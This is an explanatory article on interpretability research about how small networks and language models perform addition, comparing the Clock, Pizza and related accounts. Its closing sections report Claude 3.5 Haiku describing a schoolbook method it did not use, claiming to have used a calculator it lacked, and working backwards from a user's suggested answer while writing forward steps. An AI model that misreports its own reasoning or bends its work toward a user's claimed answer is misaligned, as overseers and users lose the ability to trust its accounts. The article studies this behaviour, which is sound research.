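METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol on only a small sample of the tasks people might give it, but modular addition is simple enough to test completely. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. With a modulus of 59, a common choice in research, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

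Many small networks have learned to add all these pairs correctly, so they give the same answer to every possible input. Researchers can also read every weight, but they still disagree about whether the networks share one procedure or use two.

The answer bears on universality, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data come to work in similar ways. Many people who study the inside of neural networks hope this is true, because otherwise they might have to analyse every network from scratch. Researchers have also proposed that language models use one of the two procedures for ordinary addition, and have used small networks of this kind in proofs about how a network works.

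### The Clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure a small transformer used to do modular addition. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network trained on only 30% of the pairs but eventually got the other 70% right. Researchers now call the procedure the Clock. The angle w between neighbouring numbers on the clock face is 360° divided by the modulus, or 30° for a modulus of 12.

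1. Place both numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the angles. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it uses two identities from trigonometry: cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Compare the result with each possible answer c. The logit for c is cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc, which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

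The logit is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle of 2, so 2 gets a logit of 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 get cos 30°, or 0.87.

The second step multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Unlike an ordinary unit, whose weights are fixed, an attention head can do this directly, because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the inputs.

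These networks aren't programmed to use a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains the circle as the result of a trade-off. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that a network will spread its answers as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions for a modulus of 97. But training usually penalises large weights. In the paper's analysis, the full spread reduces the error by an amount that stays bounded as the modulus grows, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the modulus. Even a small penalty can therefore favour the circle.

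### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a similar transformer but fixed its attention so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. The attention could then add the two points but not multiply their coordinates. The network still learned modular addition perfectly. They proposed that it used another procedure, which they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle and not on its edge.

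1. Place both numbers on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle. This gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| times the point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).
4. Compare the result with each possible answer c. The logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1 o'clock, and twice 1 is also 2. All the pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

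The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t to within about 0.17. Two units that replace negative totals with zero can compute an absolute value. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint has coordinates −0.75 and −0.43, so this method gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 in place of the cosine. Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives 0.61 in place of the sine. The point (0.32, 0.61) has an angle of about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 2, at 60°. A related network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 units for this step on one of its circles, which gave a much closer fit.

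### Opposite points and extra circles

The Clock and the Pizza give the right answer different logits. The table compares three sums that all equal 2 (mod 12).

| Sum | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 | Pizza's lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Clock's lead is 0.13 every time. The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so a Pizza with a single circle cannot tell 10 + 4 from 1 + 7, although 1 + 7 has a different answer, 8.

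No two points are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some nearly are. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On circle k, consecutive numbers are k places apart. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined, with a modulus of 59, relied mainly on circles 17, 3 and 44.

The numbers 30 and 20 are almost opposite each other on circle 3, where the Pizza's factor is 0.03. The factor is also small on circle 44, at 0.13, but it is 0.93 on circle 17. If the network weights the circles equally and adds their logits, the right answer, 50, gets a total of 1.09 and the best wrong answer gets 0.93.

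Zhong and colleagues also found a second kind of repair, which they call an accompanying pizza. It uses a partner circle on which every number's angle is doubled. Doubling 10 gives 20, which is 8 o'clock, and doubling 4 also gives 8, so the midpoint is at 8 o'clock and the opposite point is the right answer, 2. The network can add a logit that is highest at the opposite point. This logit is misleading when a and b are close together, but the Pizza's logit for the right answer is large there. If the partner's logit is given half the weight of the Pizza's, the right answer has the highest total logit for every pair, and that total never falls below 0.5.

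The network had three of these partner circles. They mattered little by the end of training, since removing them lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%.

### The evidence for two procedures

Zhong and colleagues compared the network whose attention they had held constant with one that had ordinary attention. Both added perfectly modulo 59. They believed the one with ordinary attention used the Clock.

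One measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect on a logit of slightly moving a's point with the effect of slightly moving b's point. Under the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so the effects are the same and the measure is close to 100%. Under the Clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is.

Another measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference explains the variation, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if it explains almost none.

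The team also removed all but one or a few circles from the networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

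The Pizza formula also fitted the fixed-attention network better. After the team isolated each of the network's three circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75.4% to 75.6% for the Clock formula. The Clock formula can score this high on a network that doesn't use it because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that Clock-style waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits that follow the Pizza formula exactly, so a score in the seventies is no evidence that a network uses the Clock.

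Distance irrelevance is harder to interpret. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to measure, so a real network's score depends on its imperfections. In the ordinary network, these imperfections varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues could only conjecture why.

They then trained many networks between the two extremes by mixing fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measurements changed fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like. In wider networks, this change came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Architecture did not completely determine which algorithm a network learned, because after several tries they found a wide network with ordinary attention whose measurements fitted the Pizza. They also thought a network could use the Clock on some circles and the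 Pizza on others.

Most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left them for later study.

### One algorithm for all the networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these differences are matters of detail. They propose that the networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

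The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

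This does not work for 59, which is prime, but each circle still sorts the numbers into overlapping groups of neighbours. On circle 17, the number 7 is next to 0, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. A unit tuned to this circle that responds most strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 7. The table lists the numbers within two places of 0 on the three main circles of the published Pizza network.

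| Circle | Numbers nearest to 0 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 45, 52, 7, 14 |
| 3 | 19, 39, 20, 40 |
| 44 | 51, 55, 4, 8 |

If the answer is 0, each circle favours a group made up of 0 and its neighbours on that circle, and only 0 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, after cosets, which are exact groups of numbers that share a remainder.

The researchers prove that, under this account, the number of circles a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus if the circles are chosen at random. By their formula, four circles for a modulus of 59, or eight for a modulus of 5,900, are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth of the highest possible logit. The number of circles in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

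They tested transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which are networks without attention, with one to four layers and a wide range of training settings. They replaced the input to each first-layer unit with a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b, and the networks still added perfectly across much of the range of settings. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every kind tended to learn circles that produced exact groups. This supports the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since nothing in the waves requires that tendency.

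McCracken and colleagues saw the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of implementing one algorithm. They compared them to two programs that search a maze in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently.

### A disc in both networks

Seven months later, several of the same researchers went further and argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the network with ordinary attention does not use the Clock at all.

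They looked at the numbers that enter the first layer of units after attention. If a network uses the Clock, attention has already added the angles, so each pair should land on the edge of a circle, at the angle of its sum. If it uses the Pizza, attention has only added the points, so the pairs should fill a disc.

The team downloaded the two networks Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to a group of units that shared a circle. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each. In both networks, the units were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

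A theorem explains why a disc should appear. It assumes that the input to every unit has the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most. If the two phases are equal, the input is the same as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every unit on that circle then receives a mixture of the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the pairs form the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the units receive mixtures of all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where each pair has its own point.

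The theorem also assumes that φ and ψ follow the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a. It requires at least two units and phases that vary across a range of values.

The theorem's most important assumption is that each unit's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. A unit in a Clock network would receive something like cos(w(a + b) + φ), which can't be written as such a sum for any choice of phases, so the assumption excludes the Clock from the start. The claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" therefore rests on the measurements that support this assumption.

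Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked the phases by training 703 networks of each of four kinds and recording the pair of numbers (a, b) that each unit responded to most strongly. If a unit's phases are equal, its strongest response is at a = b. Units in both kinds of transformer mostly peaked at or near a = b, as did units in a simple network that adds the two embeddings. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a scale where 0 means identical.

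The fourth kind places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, so each unit can give a and b separate weights and the phases don't have to match. Its units peaked throughout the range, and its pairs formed a torus. On the same scale, it was 0.17 to 0.20 away from the transformers.

### Clock-like logits without the Clock

The side-by-side network also shows why measures that use only the logits can mislead. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the phases are independent and random, the probability that a network of this kind adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

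Each unit responds more strongly to some pairs than to others, but these differences cancel out over many units. The factor that depends on a − b disappears, and the logit approaches a constant times cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the Clock's formula, yet the network never multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that side-by-side networks tended to have very high distance irrelevance, with a pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's.

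The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 for distance irrelevance, so they would count as Clock networks by the 2023 measure. Adding the Pizza's formula to the analysis improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. This is good evidence that the networks' logits don't follow the Pizza's pattern, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply, because a torus could produce the same logits.

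### How far the challenge succeeds

The plots of the published networks are strong evidence against a pure Clock. The ordinary network's pairs fill a disc at the point where a pure Clock's pairs would form a circle.

The case that the two networks use the same procedure is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also calculated the 2023 measures for their own networks. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, a difference they label "very strong" in their table. They correctly emphasise that neither measure always distinguishes the two kinds, but the overall difference is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the transformers are very close under all metrics. In the same tables, both transformers are far from the network that simply adds the embeddings.

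They report that the likely cause is a wave in a + b, which some first-layer units in transformers with ordinary attention receive as well as the simple waves in a and b. Attention produces this extra wave by acting as what they call a weak non-linearity. So some of the multiplication that the Clock requires does occur, though most of the input consists of simple waves.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that distance irrelevance is high partly because a network's circles compensate for one another's weak spots. But when Zhong and colleagues left the ordinary network only one circle, its accuracy still did not depend on a − b, even though no other circles could compensate. The extra wave in a + b might account for this. On the present evidence, the ordinary network seems to use a disc and a small amount of multiplication, which matches neither the Clock nor the Pizza exactly.

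### Papers from 2026

Researchers have not settled on one account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still attributes the Clock to Nanda's network. Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) presents the approximate Chinese Remainder account as the latest step but calls it a claim.

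Some of the new results bear on the assumption about simple waves. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a unit in a two-layer transformer that performs modular addition as part of a longer task. The unit's inputs almost perfectly matched an earlier theoretical construction that uses simple waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how each unit in a two-layer network without attention settles on a single circle, which the random starting weights determine. However, Memana proves that a network with only one unit can train without settling on a single circle. Such a network is too small to show much about networks with hundreds of units, but the result means that the assumption needs evidence or further conditions.

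A result from a different architecture gives some support to the Clock's central idea. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to take pictures of two numbers and draw a picture of their sum. It found products such as cos wa cos wb in the input to a feed-forward layer, before that layer's non-linear step. Networks can therefore form these products early, even if the published transformer mostly did not, but this result does not show what a one-layer transformer does.

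### When two procedures are one algorithm

Part of the dispute is factual. Researchers can measure whether the attention in a particular network adds two points or multiplies their coordinates, and the result does not depend on how they define "algorithm". The rest of the dispute is about how finely they must describe two procedures before counting them as the same.

Almost no two networks share a procedure at the finest level of description, because their weights differ, but they all share one at the coarsest level. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four kinds of network follow one map from the torus to the circle, which takes the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b. But that map is modular addition expressed geometrically, so saying that every network carries it out is close to saying that they all compute the same function. The discs are better evidence of a shared procedure,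 because a network could add correctly without a disc.

The approximate Chinese Remainder account lies between these extremes. It excludes a lookup table, for example, because a table has no circles and no groups of neighbours. McCracken and colleagues usually call it an abstract algorithm, but in their appendix they place it at Marr's computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. If it belongs there, two networks could share it and still use different algorithms in Marr's sense. They also compare it to searching a maze, which places it at the algorithmic level, but the choice of level doesn't change the evidence about the networks.

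The disc and the torus raise the same difficulty. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family because adding the matching coordinates of the torus produces the disc, but that addition loses information. For example, 10 + 4 and 1 + 7 both fall at the centre of the disc, because the numbers in each pair are opposite each other on a clock face, even though the two sums have different places on the torus. A network that uses the disc needs other circles to make up for this loss, while one that uses the torus does not.

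Two procedures can also look different only because researchers describe them differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found a confusing mixture of every possible frequency. The pattern became simple once the paper replaced each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. In this notation, multiplication becomes addition on a clock face, and the network looked Clock-like. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 becomes 2 + 3 = 5. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2.

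How much detail a description needs depends on what someone wants to predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder account is enough to estimate how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting that a network with only one circle left will fail at particular values of a − b also requires the Pizza's extra factor. Someone who deleted circles to shrink a network would need to know whether the network has that factor.

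## How language models add and how they say they add

The small networks that learned clock arithmetic could do nothing else. Language models learn addition while learning to predict text, and people can ask them how they did a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, said it added two numbers with what happened inside it. Asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, but the calculation that the researchers traced looked quite different.

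### How the team traced the calculation

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what any one unit contributes. The team therefore trained a substitute for the parts of the model that work on each position in the text separately. The substitute has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical position. Many features respond to a single thing that a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

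Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Addition allows a fuller check, so the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 shows up as evenly spaced dots.

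The substitute doesn't copy the model perfectly, so for each prompt the team adds corrections wherever the two sets of activations differ. The substitute also uses the model's own attention, so it doesn't have to compute which positions to read from. The team can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which points stand for features and arrows for their effects. Finally, they remove whatever hardly affects the answer and group the remaining features by hand.

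### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 shows parallel paths. One deals with approximate size. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

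The last digit and the rough estimate together determine the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and it would be the closest to any estimate between 90 and 100. In the schoolbook method, 6 + 9 makes 15, and the carried 1 turns eight tens into nine. Nothing in this simplified graph carries a 1, because the estimate already determines the tens digit. The full graph is more complicated and includes a path of medium precision.

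The features for particular combinations, which the team calls lookup tables, provide an intermediate step that the model needs because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and it is active when the total is positive. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals are positive, so the four contributions together are positive. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also be positive. The feature would therefore also be active for at least one pair of numbers whose sum is 4 or 6.

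The team tested the graph by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed but the rough-size path mostly survived, and the model confidently answered 98, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the team warns against reading much into such digits. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two inputs collapsed the rough-size path and left the last-digit path alone.

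The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the team replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model did not just memorise "36 + 59 = 95" as text, since it uses the same feature for a sum that isn't written out.

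### The model's account of the sum

The team asked the model for the answer in one word and then asked briefly how it had reached that answer. The model replied that it added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The team also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as for the bare sum, which suggests that the conversation had not led the model to use a different method.

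They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights towards the right next token, whatever steps that took, so its method didn't have to match its explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without the kind of hints that written explanations give.

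The model's reply is partly right about how the model added 36 and 59, since the model does look up 6 + 9, as many people do. The rest doesn't describe how the model got its answer, but the whole reply is a sound justification of that answer, and a reader can use it to check that the sum is 95.

Wrong answers might not show the difference either. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model that takes the two paths but estimates the sum at 88. A better test would change the last digits from a pair that needs a carry to a pair that doesn't, while keeping the rough size the same. Replacing 6 + 9 with 2 + 4 would give 86 under the schoolbook method, because there would be nothing to carry, and 96 under the two paths.

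### How much the graph can establish

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, the graph covers a small part of what the model does. The corrections are numbers without an interpretation, and on some prompts they make up nearly all of the graph. The substitute reuses the model's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one position and not another.

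A substitute can also match the model's activations by a different route, so it may not show how the model itself works. When the team made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The team therefore treats changes in the model's own output as the most important check. They grouped the features before measuring the effects, which guards against adjusting the groups to suit the results. However, they usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the result from the layer where it worked best.

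The evidence that the model uses two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never carries. When the researchers disrupted one path and left the other intact, the answers changed accordingly. The claim that the model never carries is based on a graph from which they had removed the weaker parts, which could have included a carry.

### Rules, circles and digits

Other researchers have looked for the method in smaller models with publicly available weights. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that these models use no single algorithm but a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. For example, one unit in Meta's Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, that unit and many others each slightly raise the logit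 of 158, and these increases add up.

The team first found which components mattered by swapping activations between prompts. In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, 200 units per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. They then compared the pattern of sums that activated each unit with a list of rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". Of the important units, 91% fitted at least one rule. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still applied to the same sums.

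Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three models arrange numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In the sum 36 + 59, 36 is 0.6 of the way round the circle of 10 and 59 is 0.9 of the way round. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of 100 they make 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, compared with 36° on the circle of 10, so the circle of 100 is better for rough size and the circle of 10 for the last digit. The line helps to tell 95 from 195, which share a position on every circle.

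To test whether the helix mattered, the researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted an activation built only from the right number's position on the helix. That position takes nine numbers to describe, two for each circle and one for the line. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the insertion raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's complete activation raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard nine-number statistical summary of that activation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to the shape's flexibility.

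They conclude that the models add by the Clock procedure, rotating the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This is convincing evidence of where the addition happens. Finding the sum on a circle shows that the model has computed it by that point, but doesn't show that the model did so by multiplying coordinates. Some of the small networks for clock arithmetic produced Clock-like logits without multiplying coordinates.

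Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found separate groups of units for the hundreds, tens and ones digits. This is surprising in a model such as Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes a number like 578 as a single token rather than digit by digit. The team chose units whose activation best distinguished one digit sum from another, such as 7 + 1 from 7 + 2, then swapped the activations of one group between two sums. When they replaced the ones-digit group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the model's answer often became 573.

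The swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These effects are substantial, but the team reports them for the best of seven levels of strictness for the selection. The selection was also broad. In Llama 3 8B, the three groups together included about 60% of the units in each layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

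### What happens to the carry

Baeumel and colleagues made sure none of these sums needed a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on only one digit from each number. To test for carrying, they then took 347 + 231 = 578 and swapped in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group passed on a carry, the answer would become 582. If it supplied only a last digit, the answer would become 572.

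The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. In Llama 3 8B, the units group therefore seems to produce the last digit, while something else handles the carry. That could be a separate carry detector, which would still have been working on 7 + 1 and would have found no carry, or an estimate of the answer's rough size, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment rules out the arrangement most like the school method but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

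A model that writes one digit at a time has to start with the leftmost digit, but a carry from the right can change that digit. A pupil avoids this problem by working from right to left, whereas the model has to anticipate the carry before it writes the digits further right. Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers this way. When the model was choosing the hundreds digit, they found a large group of units for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that soon faded, and none for the ones. They suggest that the model uses the tens only to judge whether there will be a carry.

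Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, by giving it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous value, which they call the carry potential. For a given position, this is the total of the first column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives the 6 in 651.

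On this account, the model gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the carry potential and rounds it down. A small reading error doesn't change the result at 1.51, but it can near a whole number. Suppose the reading errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A true potential of 0.98 would then be read as above 1 about a third of the time, and the model would write a digit one too high. At 0.5 this would practically never happen. Most of the errors that Wen and colleagues observed were indeed near whole numbers, with few in between.

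They also trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's activations. These could often recover the right digit when the model had written a wrong one, and comparing two such readings let the team correct many of the mistakes. But the model may not use the right digit even when it is present in the activations. The team also had to infer which carry the model had used from the digit it wrote, assuming it had added the column correctly.

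Of these models, Qwen3-4B comes closest to carrying. But it estimates a continuous quantity in advance, which is very different from adding the ones digits and carrying the 1.

### Whether the accounts compete

The studies cover different models and very different sums.

| Study | Models | Sums | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two numbers from 0 to 99 | Rough size and last digit in parallel |
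| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Two numbers, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Many independent rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Two numbers from 0 to 99 | Rotation on a helix |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Two three-digit numbers, mostly without carries | A group of units for each digit |
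| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three ten-digit numbers | A carry on a sliding scale |

Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. A unit that follows the rule "the result is even" is reading the circle that repeats every 2 numbers. A unit that responds to results from 900 to 999 is responding to a hundreds digit of 9. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 most selective units per digit and layer and found the evenness rule in the units group and the 900s rule in the hundreds group. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of the digit circuits, though they call this preliminary. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit path likewise corresponds fairly well to the small circles, and the rough-size path to the large one.

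But the accounts partly conflict. The study that found rules and the study that found rotation both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues maintain that circles are only one part of a more complicated mechanism. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku support this view, because they respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that repeating waves don't describe well. The helix also did worse than the nine-number summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so these models probably use more than a helix to represent numbers.

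Errors might help to decide whether a model adds by rotation or by a collection of rules. A true rotation works equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules should fail where the rules are weak. GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, so there are plenty of errors to study. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. More rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but together those rules gave slightly less support to the right answer. This fits a collection of rules, but it would also fit an imprecise rotation, so someone would have to work out which sums each account predicts the model will miss.

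The researchers' expectations probably shape these results too. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they drew up the list of rules themselves, from patterns that people can recognise. A team will find the kind of structure it looks for, whether circles or units that fit digits. Interventions support each account, but they can confirm that a description captures something real without showing that it is the best one. Nikankin and colleagues also note that researchers have found recognisable algorithms for modular and binary arithmetic in small networks trained only on such tasks, and that it is unclear whether those findings apply to large models trained on general text. None of the five studies examined a leading model of 2026.

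### Steps written before the answer

The model explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had given the answer. The reasoning that models now write before they answer is more likely to describe their method, because each new token depends on the text so far. If a model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it, that written result is part of how it reaches the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three pieces of written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8 and so arrived at 0.8. The graph showed that it did take the square root of 64, so its explanation was faithful, meaning that it matched the steps the model took.

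In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it had no way to calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph suggested that it was guessing, though the team couldn't rule out a calculation that their method missed. For example, the model might have favoured digits that are common in cosines, since the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

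The third prompt asked for the same cosine as a step in a longer problem, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. After finding the cosine, the model was supposed to multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it instead divided 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written steps start with the cosine and use it to reach the answer.

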